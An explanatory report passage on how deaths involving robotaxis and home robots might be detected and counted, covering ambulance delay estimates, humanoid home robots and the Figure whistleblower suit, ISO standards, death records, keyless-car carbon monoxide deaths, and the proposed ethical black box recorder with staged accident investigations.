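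The estimate depends on several simplifications. The formula comes from one county more than 30 years ago, and most people in cardiac arrest have a worse chance of survival than the patients it describes. It assumes that the chance of survival falls in a straight line, reaching zero at about 12 minutes without CPR, so it cannot hold for very late ambulances. The estimate also leaves out strokes, severe bleeding and fires.

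The formula also doesn't fit the San Francisco patient, who had severe leg injuries and was already in the ambulance. Crews treat a cardiac arrest on the spot, so a delay in reaching the patient matters most. But a patient who is bleeding badly may need a surgeon, and a delay in leaving for the hospital can be just as dangerous.

Ordinary traffic also delays ambulances, probably for much more time in total. If congestion added 30 seconds to each of 100,000 ambulance trips, and one in 100 was again for a cardiac arrest, 1,000 patients would each have a chance of survival 2.75 percentage points lower. That is about 27 deaths, or 25 times the robotaxi figure. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a city that wants to save the most lives might start with bus lanes and traffic lights.

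Robotaxis add to the delays caused by congestion, so congestion does not excuse them. To judge them fairly, a city would need to know how often they block ambulances per mile driven, and for how long, compared with cars that people drive. When California allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand in August 2023, state commissioner John Reynolds, formerly Cruise's general counsel, acknowledged that regulators did not yet have the data to compare automated vehicles with human drivers.

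### Linking the records

Four sets of records, held by different organisations, could show how long a robotaxi delayed emergency services and whether the delay is likely to have harmed the patient.

| Record | Usual holder | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the call, dispatch, arrival, loading and departure, with the ambulance's GPS track | Dispatch centre or ambulance service | When and where the ambulance slowed, turned back or waited |
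| The robotaxi's video, position, detections, commands and exclusion zones | Robotaxi company | Whether it blocked the only route, and why it stopped |
| Recordings and times of calls to remote operators, with the instructions they sent | Robotaxi company | How long the company took to answer and move the car |
| Condition when the crew arrived, heart rhythm, treatment, outcome and any autopsy | Ambulance service, hospital or medical examiner | Whether the patient could have been saved, and how much the lost time mattered |

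Somebody has to link these records by incident and check that their clocks were synchronized. A one-minute error would hardly matter in most traffic studies, but it would cover most of the disputed 90 seconds in San Francisco. Companies and hospitals also have to keep the records long enough for someone to request them. A crew that finds another way round may never report the blockage, and the robotaxi company may then delete the video before anyone asks for it.

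Researchers could use linked records from many incidents to compare patients whose ambulances met a stopped robotaxi with similar patients whose ambulances did not. They would need to match patients by type of emergency, distance and time of day, because robotaxis are most common in busy city centres, where ambulances are slow anyway. Hospitals could share outcomes with the researchers under privacy rules, without publishing names. The researchers could then estimate how many deaths the delays caused, even if they could not identify which patients died because of them.

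## Home robots: what could go wrong and what would be recorded

Dispatchers and ambulance crews log the time of every stage of an emergency call, so their records show when an ambulance was blocked. But a death at home often has no witness, and the first record may be made hours later, when a relative finds the body. If a robot contributed to the death, its own data may be the only record of what happened.

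### Robots in homes in late 2026

Millions of households own a robot vacuum cleaner or lawn mower, but robots with arms and legs are still rare. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Zhou thinks only a few thousand were used for work and most of the others were bought for entertainment. These figures include robots in factories and warehouses.

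The best-known humanoid for the home is NEO, made by 1X. It is 5 feet 6 inches tall, soft-bodied and slow-moving, and costs $20,000 or $499 a month (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X planned to deliver the first ones to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that robots from 1X's new California factory were going first to 1X's own testing programmes, including tests in homes. It is unclear how many customers, if any, had received one by early December.

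*Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, reports that the start-up Tuesday Labs is taking deposits for a two-legged home robot that it does not expect to deliver in the US before 2028. The Chinese company Unitree lists its H2, which is not aimed mainly at homes, at $29,900. The H2 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms.

NEO is only partly autonomous. According to The Robot Report, 1X said the robot would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself from the first day. If the robot doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. 1X says in a press release that a newer version of the software can work out and carry out actions in countless situations. But the Russian technology magazine Computerra reported in October, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), that NEO worked under an operator wearing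 a virtual-reality headset. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, also thought NEO still lacked reliable autonomy.

Control of a home robot may have passed between its software and a human in the middle of a task, as can happen with driver assistance in a car, so an investigator can't assume that the software was in control.

### How a robot could contribute to a death

The table below lists possible accidents, based on what these machines do. It is not a record of accidents that have happened.

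| Failure | How it could happen | What it would look like | Evidence of the robot's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling on or tripping someone | The robot loses its balance, or stops on a dark landing | An ordinary fall | Its position and movements; damage to its body |
| Trapping or blocking someone | It pins a frail person against furniture, or stops in a doorway during a fire | A collapse, or a failure to escape | Its position; the force its motors applied |
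| Battery fire | A damaged cell overheats while charging | An electrical fire in the house | The remains of the battery; temperatures already sent to the maker |
| Mistake with medicine or food | It brings the wrong bottle, or food that the person is allergic to | An accidental overdose or allergic reaction | Camera images; the instruction it received |
| Failing to call for help | It does not recognise a collapse, or has lost its connection | A natural death | What it detected and when; network records |
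| Error by a remote operator | The operator misjudges a distance on a delayed video picture | Any of the accidents above | Video of the session; the operator's commands |

A robot can injure someone just by falling over. If a robot as tall as the H2 toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 16 mph. A real robot might bend its knees or put out an arm, and NEO's soft body should reduce the harm. Responders who found a large robot lying on someone would probably ask about the robot.

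A death is harder to trace to a robot that trips someone and then moves away. Falls kill many older people, so people may not suspect the robot. A family may also wrongly blame a robot that went to someone who had already fallen, because they find it standing over the body. A timestamped log of the robot's position could show whether it arrived before or after the fall.

A home robot's lithium-ion battery can start a fire, but it can also burst in a fire that began elsewhere, so finding a burnt battery doesn't establish that it was the source. Investigators would have to use burn patterns, wiring and witnesses to work out where the fire started. The fire may destroy the robot's memory, leaving only the data already sent to the maker.

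If someone dies after taking the wrong medicine, a laboratory may be able to identify what the person swallowed, but not whether the person or the robot chose the bottle. A forgetful person could have picked the wrong one without the robot. The robot may also have fetched exactly what someone told it to fetch, so investigators would need the instruction as well as an image of the label.

A robot that fails to call for help raises the same problem as a delayed ambulance, since nobody may be able to tell whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient. The maker's promises also matter. According to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, 1X eventually wants NEO to assist elderly parents and people with disabilities but admits it is still working on those uses. A family might still visit less often because they think the robot is keeping watch.

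When an operator is guiding the robot, that person may be the only witness to an accident, but the company employs the operator and probably holds the video. NEO has privacy features that blur faces and keep it out of chosen rooms. These are sensible in a home, but blurring faces could make it harder to see whether someone was conscious. Before blaming human error, investigators should also ask whether the operator had a clear picture and enough time to react.

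### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, has made the most detailed public allegations about the dangers of humanoid robots. He sued Figure in a California federal court on 21 November 2025, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

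Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. Early in 2025 the chief executive asked him what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel wrote a safety plan, but says the chief executive skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version. He also alleges that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors.

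In July 2025 he tested how hard a robot could hit. According to the complaint, the robot hit with 20 times the force at which people feel pain and, by his calculation, more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. He says he pushed for an emergency stop button, and that Figure cooperated at first but then largely dropped the work. Figure fired him in September.

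Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. The court does not appear to have ruled on his claims as of early December 2026.

Gruendel says that the day after the July test, an executive praised his work and told him he had received a $10,000 raise. If so, a dismissal for poor performance two months later would be less plausible. But Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* cites a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised Figure's approach to safety. The post came before the impact test, and employees often praise their employers in public, so it is weak evidence about whether his later warnings were justified.

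The force measurements, if accurate, show what the robot could do to someone but not how likely that was. They mostly concern the Figure 02. The company has since introduced the Figure 03, which it intends for household chores (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*), and that robot may hit less hard.

The alleged lack of a system for tracking near misses may matter more for tracing a death than how hard the robot can hit. If a robot later struck someone at home, investigators would want to know whether the same arm movement had happened in the laboratory. A company that had not recorded the refrigerator incident could truthfully tell them it had no record of such a movement.

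### What the safety standards cover

The main international standard for robots that help people at home is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers personal-care robots, including servant robots that move around and handle objects, robots that support a person's body and robots that carry people. It does not cover medical devices. The standard requires the maker to identify hazards, remove them by design where possible, add protection against those it can't remove and warn the user about any risk that is left. The hazards include collisions, loss of balance, batteries and wrong decisions by the software. In the United States, a company can generally sell a robot without following the standard, although a court might treat the standard as evidence of what a careful maker would have done.

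Cutting the power is the usual way to make a robot safe, but it can be dangerous with a robot that walks. A factory arm's brakes hold it in place, while a two-legged robot without power falls over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. It may need to crouch or sit first, which takes time and working software. In 2025 an ISO committee was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to keep balancing. That draft was for industrial robots, so it would not directly settle what a home robot should do when, for example, a child is holding its leg.

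These standards aim to prevent injuries, so a robot could meet them and still leave investigators with little evidence. Cars have event data recorders in a common format. Researchers have proposed an equivalent for home robots, but none is in general use.

### A fall on the stairs, from the ambulance to the statistics

Suppose a robot carries laundry upstairs for an 82-year-old man who lives alone. It leaves the basket on the top step and returns to its charger. That night the man trips over the basket, falls and dies of a head injury. His daughter finds him in the morning.

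| Record | What it would probably contain | How the robot could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance and police reports | The position of the body, his injuries, the basket | Nobody asks who put the basket there |
| Coroner's or medical examiner's file | His medical history, an examination, perhaps an autopsy | The fall explains the injuries |
| Death certificate | Head injury; accident; "fell down stairs" | The certifier describes the fall and not what led to it |
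| National death statistics | A code for a fall on stairs | There is no code for a robot |
| Emergency-department injury data | Nothing | He never reached a hospital |
| Maker's report to the regulator | Nothing, unless the maker hears of the death | Nobody tells the maker, or the maker sees no defect |

The coroner or medical examiner decides how far to investigate. Medical examiners are doctors, but in many places the coroner is an elected official who doesn't have to be a doctor. If an elderly man is found dead at the bottom of his stairs with a head injury and no signs of violence, either official may reasonably decide that an autopsy is unnecessary. An autopsy would not show the robot's part in the fall, although it might show that he had a stroke at the top of the stairs and that the basket was irrelevant.

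The standard US death certificate has a space for describing how an injury occurred, where the word "robot" could appear if the certifier knew to write it. Coders then translate the certificate into codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which has one code for falls on stairs and another that covers both household machinery and powered hand tools. Even someone struck by a robot would therefore be counted with people injured by drills.

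The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for most household products, also learns of injuries through its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System. The system collects emergency-department records from about 100 hospitals and uses them to estimate national totals. Each record has a product code and a short description, so a researcher could find a case if a nurse had written "tripped over robot". The system works well for common injuries, such as falls from ladders, but because the country has thousands of emergency departments, it could easily miss the first few injuries involving a new product.

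The CPSC also collects death certificates from the states, and anyone, including relatives and coroners, can send it a report about a product. In this case, the daughter would first have to suspect the robot.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the maker must also tell the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the maker isn't sure, it may normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The CPSC treats the maker as knowing whatever it would have known had it taken reasonable care, so it can't avoid this duty by ignoring complaints.

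Unlike a carmaker under the Standing General Order, the robot's maker has to judge whether its product is dangerous before it has a duty to report. If the maker concludes that the robot put the basket where it was told to, it may report nothing. Even if it reports, federal law restricts what the CPSC can publish about a named company's product, so other families might not find out.

Police at the scene could ask which machines in the house can move, photograph them where they stand, and write down the make and serial number of each. They could then ask the robot's maker to preserve the data from that night before the robot overwrites its memory or the family resets it. If the log showed that the man had moved the basket himself after the robot put it away, that would clear the robot.

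### Forty-one deaths found by keyword

Accidental deaths in the United States are recorded much better at work than at home, yet researchers have still struggled to identify the workplace deaths that involved robots. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census meant to include every fatal injury at work. The census draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government investigations, usually with at least two documents for each death. It assigns a code to the object that caused the injury, but no code is only for robots. Surgical robots, for example, share a code with other medical equipment.

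Layne therefore searched the written descriptions of the deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot" (a robot designed to work beside people), "driverless" and "laser guided". He then read each result to check that a robot was involved, and confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. In 78 per cent of them, the robot hit or otherwise touched the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor.

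The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the 41 descriptions. Layne found the other five (12 per cent) by searching for other words. He suggests that "manipulator" or "autonomous mobile robot" might have turned up more, and he believes his total is too low. Of the 41 deaths, 29 were officially coded under machinery, seven under vehicles and five under other headings.

A search can also return deaths that robots didn't cause, which inflates the count if no one reads the entries. Layne rejected deaths in which "robot" appeared only because the worker's normal job involved one. The accidents tagged "Robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a list from the federal workplace safety agency, include one from April 2023 titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes".

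The total depends heavily on such choices. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. Layne found 20 fewer over a period two years longer. The earlier count may have used a broader definition of a robot or looser checks.

Descriptions do improve when people start paying attention. Among the deaths Layne found, 53 per cent of descriptions from 1992 to 2004 mentioned the type of robot, compared with 91 per cent from 2005 to 2017. The census had also given its staff more space to write. When Layne's study appeared, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering a separate code for robots, which would remove much of the guesswork.

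No similar census covers people who die by accident in their own homes. If a robot fell on a paid carer and killed them, the death would belong in the workplace census, where a researcher might find it, but the death of a person receiving care would not. Most of the workplace deaths involved a large machine that crushed or struck somebody in front of colleagues or inside a marked safety cage. If records can omit the robot in those cases, they are more likely to omit one that caused a fatal fall by leaving a basket on the stairs.

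### Keyless cars left running

Keyless car ignition, another household product, has already caused deaths that the usual records did not count. The driver carries a small radio transmitter, or fob, and starts and stops the engine by pressing a button. Some drivers park in a garage attached to the house, take the fob indoors and do not notice that the quiet engine is still running. Carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell or colour, fills the garage and then the house.

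*Deadly Convenience* (Jeans and De Puy Kamp, 2018), a *New York Times* investigation, describes one such death. In 2017, Fred Schaub drove his Toyota into the garage of his Florida home and took the fob inside. He was found dead in bed 29 hours later. His son said that after 75 years of driving, Schaub thought taking the key meant the car was off.

Officials and engineers had treated the hazard mainly as driver error. In 2002 NHTSA's chief lawyer warned carmakers that keyless ignitions would be prone to mishaps caused by human error, and the engineers' society that later studied the problem wrote of "user-instigated errors". The drivers did forget to press the button, but investigators who stop at that explanation may not ask why so many people were making the same mistake in cars of this type.

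Journalists and campaigners did most of the counting. No federal agency kept comprehensive records, and by the end of 2016 NHTSA had investigated only four fatal incidents. Jeans and De Puy Kamp identified 28 deaths and 45 injuries since 2006 from news reports, lawsuits, police and fire records, and cases collected by campaigners. By June 2019 the *Detroit Free Press* put the total at 37 deaths since 2005, according to Fleet Management Weekly's *New Legislation Could Prevent Keyless Cars From Killing* (2019). These figures are minimums, since they include only deaths that someone had linked to a keyless car.

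NHTSA told senators that it lacked data because the cases "fall outside NHTSA's normal data acquisition channels". Its reply is quoted in *NHTSA Snuffs Carbon Monoxide Safeguards* (2019), a press release from PEER, a group that represents public employees. These people had died in bed, while NHTSA's data come mostly from crashes on public roads.

Firefighters in Palm Beach County, Florida, which has many older residents, noticed the pattern because the same crews kept going to the same kind of call. They began giving out carbon monoxide detectors and signs that read "Is Your Car Off?". Between March 2016 and October 2017, after a public campaign, the fire department recorded a 30 per cent fall in carbon monoxide incidents caused by vehicles.

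National regulators moved much more slowly. In 2011 NHTSA proposed requiring extra warning beeps, which would have cost the whole industry less than $500,000 a year. Carmakers objected, partly because they feared that louder warnings would annoy customers, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Has the Most Keyless Ignition Related Deaths, But Takes no Action*. They also criticised NHTSA for relying on consumer complaints. Safety campaigners disliked the proposal because they thought beeps would work less well than switching off the engine automatically. NHTSA postponed the rule three times.

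Some makers added automatic shutoffs anyway. Ford's system switches off an idling engine after 30 minutes if the fob is not in the car, and General Motors added a shutoff to some cars in a 2015 recall, at $5 per car. Toyota's engineers concluded that its warnings were inadequate, but the company rejected their suggestions of flashing lights and a distinctive sound, according to testimony in a lawsuit. Toyota and Lexus cars accounted for almost half of the deaths and injuries that Jeans and De Puy Kamp found. Toyota said its system met or exceeded all federal safety standards.

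In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic shutoff in keyless cars (Safety Research & Strategies, *Congress Forces NHTSA to Address Keyless Safety Hazards*). NHTSA had still not published a proposal by November 2025, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Markey (2025).

Home robots most resemble the car cases in how deaths are counted. In both, the product can work as designed, the victim is often old and alone, and a human mistake seems to fully explain the death. The responsible agency may also not be looking for such deaths. The CPSC has an advantage over NHTSA because it is supposed to monitor deaths at home, but it could connect a death to a robot only if someone mentioned the robot.

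Carbon monoxide leaves a chemical trace in the blood and sometimes a cherry-red rash, and firefighters can measure the gas in the house and follow it to the car. A robot that causes a fall leaves no such trace, but one with cameras and a wireless link might record the whole accident. Older keyless cars generally had no way to report to their makers that an engine had been running for hours in a closed garage. A home robot's maker might be able to recognise the second or third similar fall long before a newspaper could, but only if it looked for falls in the data and kept the data long enough to compare them.

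## A staged robot accident and a black box for robots

A home robot's maker can look for a pattern of falls only if the robot keeps a usable record of each one. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a standard recorder for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it irresponsible to put robots among people without one. Winfield (2017), in *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, argued that nobody could properly investigate a robot accident without one, and UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* adds that the law should require it. Winfield and Jirotka's research project, RoboTIPS, then drafted a specification and staged accidents with volunteers to test the recorder.

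### What the recorder would save

A robot's software takes in sensor readings, chooses an action, and sends commands to the motors. The black box would record all three, with the date and time. Data would flow only from the robot to the black box, so that the black box could not affect what the robot does.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, list the fields in version 0.1 of an open standard. Every record carries a checksum, and there are three types:

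| Record | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the robot | Name and maker of the robot; name and version of the recorder; contact details of a responsible person | Robot's version, serial number and operator |
| Index | Number of records; dates and times of the oldest and newest; where the next one goes | Maker's own fields |
| Operating data | Time on the robot's own clock | Movements commanded and made; battery level; touch, infrared, line-following, rotation, acceleration and temperature readings; sound clips; camera stills; commands received and replies given; decisions and reasons; Wi-Fi status; maker's own fields |

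Winfield's prototype, described in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), could record the reason for a decision along with the decision itself. For example, it could store a code for "turn left", the angle of 40 degrees and the reason "avoid obstacle right". Without the reason, an investigator would know that the robot had turned but not what it had reacted to.

Unlike a car's event data recorder, the robot recorder would run all the time and overwrite its oldest records when full. That suits a home, where a robot could fail to respond when someone collapses, with no impact to trigger a recording. But it would take readings less often than US cars, which record speed twice a second. By default, it would log motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and a camera still every ten, so a robot could knock somebody over between readings.

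*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) says little about protecting the data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) had described a rugged unit that would survive an accident, but the draft leaves out the hardware. Its checksum would detect accidental damage, but it is not cryptographic, so someone could alter a record and calculate a new checksum to match. The draft also asks for a 64-bit checksum but leaves room for only 32 bits. Winfield calls the draft incomplete and invites corrections.

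A bigger weakness is that nearly all the operating data are optional. Robots differ, so no single list would suit them all, but a maker could comply with this draft by recording little more than the time. Winfield and Jirotka's project aimed for separate standards for care robots, toys and vehicles, each of which could set a useful minimum.

### Rose's fall, on paper

Winfield and colleagues also worked through an imaginary investigation in their 2020 chapter. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, falls in her kitchen. A neighbour finds her, and a paramedic notices the robot moving about aimlessly. The robot should have called for help but has not.

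The investigators photograph the flat and interview Rose, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the retirement complex. They also get a report from Rose's doctor and the last 24 hours of data from the robot's black box. Rose remembers slipping from a chair while reaching into a high cupboard. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to her smart-home hub, including around the time she fell, and that its camera and navigation sensors were producing bad data. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem.

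The team uses a method called why-because analysis. They list what happened, along with what should have happened but did not, and draw a graph linking each event to its causes. To test a link, they ask whether the later event would still have occurred without the earlier one. The graph separates Rose's fall from the robot's failure to raise the alarm, which had several causes:

- Rose was too weak to make herself heard more than two metres away, and the robot was probably further off.
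- The robot's own sensors were damaged and missed the fall.
- The sensors around the flat could not reach the robot, because they sent their data through the hub.
- Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, which also depended on the hub.

Even if the robot had detected the fall, it could not have made a call because it had no working connection. The team concludes that the robot did not cause the fall but failed in one of its main safety functions. The team recommends a backup mobile connection and an automatic alert to an engineer when the Wi-Fi fails.

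The team's claim that the cleaner's disinfectant wipes "almost certainly" damaged the sensors is less convincing. A log can show bad readings, but someone would have to examine the sensors to find out what damaged them. The finding that the robot did not cause the fall also relies heavily on Rose's memory. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) had planned a harder version in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, with bruises on Rose's legs that matched a robot running into them. If Rose had died in that version, investigators would have needed the robot's position and touch readings to tell whether it hit her before she fell, after she fell or not at all.

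### Acting out the accidents

The project ran a pilot of this scenario in April 2022, with a Pepper robot in a mock flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Five colleagues played the resident, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and manager. All were men, so the character Rose was renamed Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole story, so the others could give honest accounts of what they had noticed. Two colleagues from Oxford, who also did not know the story, inspected the scene and the robot, read the log and questioned the witnesses.

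Winfield reports that they correctly worked out the robot's part, although some of the testimony was unreliable. He withheld the details so he could reuse the scenario, though the 2020 chapter already included a solution to much the same story. According to RoboTIPS, a specialist in accident investigation and another in robot safety also reached the right answer in the full run that July.

In June 2023 the project staged an investigation of a scenario in which a girl had become addicted to her robot dog. A computer virus had changed the dog's behaviour and added to her distress. For ethical reasons the team acted out only the investigation, not the harm. The investigators used the log and the witnesses to find the cause of the misbehaviour, but the project's short account does not specify which log entries revealed the virus.

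A third scenario, in February 2024, raised a question that the investigators could not settle. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulated accident, which involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to make lifting easier. Paul is wearing one in a warehouse when he scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes alone. A colleague finds him unconscious after a box has hit his face. Paul later says that the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from raising his hands.

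Mike said that Paul had pushed him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which supported Paul. But an unplanned fault that day had kept the recorder from saving data from the sensors on Paul's arm muscles, so the investigators could not be confident. Even that data might not have settled the question, because Paul could have tensed his arms to keep his balance. The recorder also took readings only once a second, so it could have missed a quick shove.

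The investigators were much surer about the box. Every reading in the log had dropped to zero, which they took to mean that the exoskeleton had lost power while Paul was lifting. That was the right answer, though the organisers had deliberately cut the power when the volunteer was not moving a box.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", yet they also report that a faulty recorder could produce the same zeros. The paramedic's account helps resolve this ambiguity, because he had found the exoskeleton too stiff to move. The debriefing produced a simple remedy, which is to record a regular "heartbeat" entry showing that the robot is on and working. If the heartbeats stop but a recorder with its own battery keeps writing the time, the robot has probably failed. If all the entries stop, the recorder itself may have failed.

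The investigators also wished they had read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

### What role-play can test

The organisers of a staged accident know what happened, so they can check the investigators' answer, which nobody can do after a real death. Staging an accident also exposes practical problems, such as the missing muscle data, that a written specification would not.

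The staged accident shows little about how a company behaves when it may have to pay damages. The exoskeleton's maker lent the device and helped to plan the event, whereas Tesla told the court in the Key Largo case that it had no more data. The investigations also lasted a day instead of months. The project's accounts do not describe a second team working on the same accident without the log, so they cannot show how much the recorder helped. The project had planned to keep its own researchers off the investigating teams, but Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had helped to write the 2020 chapter and knew the method well, though he did not know the story of the accident.

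Witnesses can miss or forget what a robot did, which is another reason to keep a log. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes online interviews that used drawings and a narrator to help 22 people imagine finding Rose on the floor. When the interviewer asked them minutes later to recall what they had done and seen, several did not mention that the robot had spoken to them or moved closer, even when asked about it. Some may not have been concentrating, since they were at home looking at pictures. A real neighbour would have more reason to pay attention, but mostly to the injured person.

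### A worked log

Suppose a woman falls in her kitchen and her robot does nothing. The invented log below uses the draft's fields where they exist, but a maker would have to add its own fields for the fall-detection setting and the position.

| Time | Entry | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | Fall detection on | Somebody had switched the feature off |
| 14:02:04 | Battery at 81 per cent | The robot had run out of power |
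| 14:02:06 | Sound clip: a heavy thud | She fell at another time, when the robot was elsewhere |
| 14:02:06 | Position: hall, five metres from her, as it was two seconds earlier | The robot knocked her over |
| 14:02:10 | Camera still: she is on the kitchen floor, visible through the door | She was out of view |
| 14:02:14 | Sound clip: "Help me", clear above a fan | The fan drowned out her voice |
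| 14:02:15 | Command received: "help me" | The software misheard the words |
| 14:02:16 | Wi-Fi connected, strong signal | The robot was offline |
| 14:02:16 | Decision: wait. Reason: "user exercising" | The software recognised the fall but could not act on it |
| 14:02:18 | Wheels: no movement commanded, none made | A jammed wheel kept the robot from reaching her |

The Next Web (2022) raises the possibility of a loud fan or misunderstood speech. The recorder needs both sound entries, the raw audio and the text, because an investigator with only the text could not tell a noisy room from poor speech recognition.

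The remaining explanation is that the software mistook a fallen woman for one doing floor exercises. The log does not show why it made that mistake. It also does not rule out that the robot caused the fall, because the robot might have left something on the kitchen floor that morning.

The draft makes two log entries optional, the decision and the Wi-Fi status. Without them, the other eight entries fit two different accidents. In one, the software classified her fall as exercise and never tried to call. In the other, it detected the fall and tried to call, but had no connection. The makers would need to improve the fall detection in the first case and add a backup connection in the second, but they could not determine from this log which fix was needed.

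Either of the missing entries would help. The decision entry alone would show that the software never tried to call, so the connection did not matter. The Wi-Fi status alone would make a failed connection less likely, though the internet could have been down even with a strong signal from the router. Without either entry, investigators could look for the robot's connection in the router's own records, or run the saved image and sound through the same version of the software to check whether it again classified her as exercising.

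### Robots run by neural networks and remote operators

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a black box would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is realistic for a robot that follows written rules, because its software can record which rule it applied. But a robot run end to end by a neural network, like some newer driving systems, may never produce a decision that a four-digit code can describe.

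The recorder in such a robot should save what investigators need to rerun the model. If a remote employee sometimes guides the robot, the recorder should also save what that person saw and did.

| Extra entry | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and a cryptographic checksum, with a working copy kept by the maker | Which software to use in a replay |
| All instructions, including the maker's standing ones and the owner's exact words | Whether the robot did what somebody told it to do |
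| Camera frames as the model received them, after any cropping or blurring | What the model could have detected |
| Settings that control random choices in the model | Whether a replay should give the same result |
| Each change of control between software and operator | Who was moving the robot |
| Operator's commands, and the video the operator received, with delays | Whether the operator made a mistake or had a poor view |

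Delays matter because the operator reacts to an old picture. If the video arrives half a second late and the robot's hand is moving at one metre a second, the hand is half a metre further on than it appears.

The draft lets makers add up to 99 fields of their own, so a company could add all of these today. But if each company chose its own labels and units, investigators would again need the maker to explain the log. The default of one reading every two seconds would also have to change, because if a model sends 50 commands a second to each joint, the log would capture only one in 100.

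### Storage and privacy at home

Storage is cheap enough that it should rarely limit what a robot records. The draft's example of a camera still takes 307,200 bytes. Saving one every ten seconds would take about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or twice that in the text format the draft specifies. Sensor and motor readings every two seconds would add only about 22 megabytes a day, even at 500 bytes a record. Saving all 50 commands a second for each of 20 motors, the number in a Pepper robot, would take roughly 350 megabytes a day at four bytes per command. Continuous video needs more space, about 22 gigabytes a day for one camera at a modest two megabits a second.

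Privacy is the harder problem, because a recorder in a home could capture people undressing, arguing or talking to a doctor, including visitors and carers who never agreed to it. A thief, an abusive relative or the maker could misuse the recordings. In their 2020 chapter, Winfield and colleagues list both invasions of privacy and a lack of accident logs as hazards of robots. Reducing one can worsen the other. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *RoAD* project set out to study the same conflict in vehicle recorders, including what the public would accept.

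A short rolling buffer limits how much data anyone can steal or misuse. But if the recorder keeps only the last 30 minutes and a relative finds the body the next morning, it will have overwritten its recording of the death. Locking the data against overwriting when the robot detects a fall would not have helped in the worked log, where the robot failed to detect one. A better arrangement would keep different data for different periods, such as three days of stills and a month of positions, decisions and software versions, which is roughly nine gigabytes at the draft's default rates. The robot could also lock everything if the resident had not moved or spoken for several hours, or when a paramedic pressed a button on it.

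Another option is to save a list of what the software detected, such as "person, kitchen, lying down", instead of images. This is much less intrusive, but it cannot reveal when the software missed or mislabelled an object. If a robot brought the wrong medicine, the log might list "heart tablets" when the bottle held something else. Saving a few stills when the robot handles something or comes close to a person would preserve some of that evidence without filming the whole day.

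Encryption protects the recordings from thieves, but someone has to hold the key. A key held only by the resident may be lost when they die, and if only the maker holds it, the family must rely on the maker to hand over evidence that may count against it. The key could instead be split among the household, the maker and an independent body, so that any two of them could unlock the data after a death or serious injury. The family and the independent body could then read the log without the maker's consent, and the maker could not read it alone.

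## Waymo's crash record and what fleet statistics can reveal

A recorder can explain a single accident only if somebody suspects the machine and reads the log, but fleet statistics can reveal a problem that nobody suspected. If a company's cars were causing deaths that police blamed on other drivers or bad luck, those cars should still be in more fatal crashes per mile than cars with human drivers. Waymo's fleet is the best one for testing this because other robotaxi companies don't publish comparable mileage.

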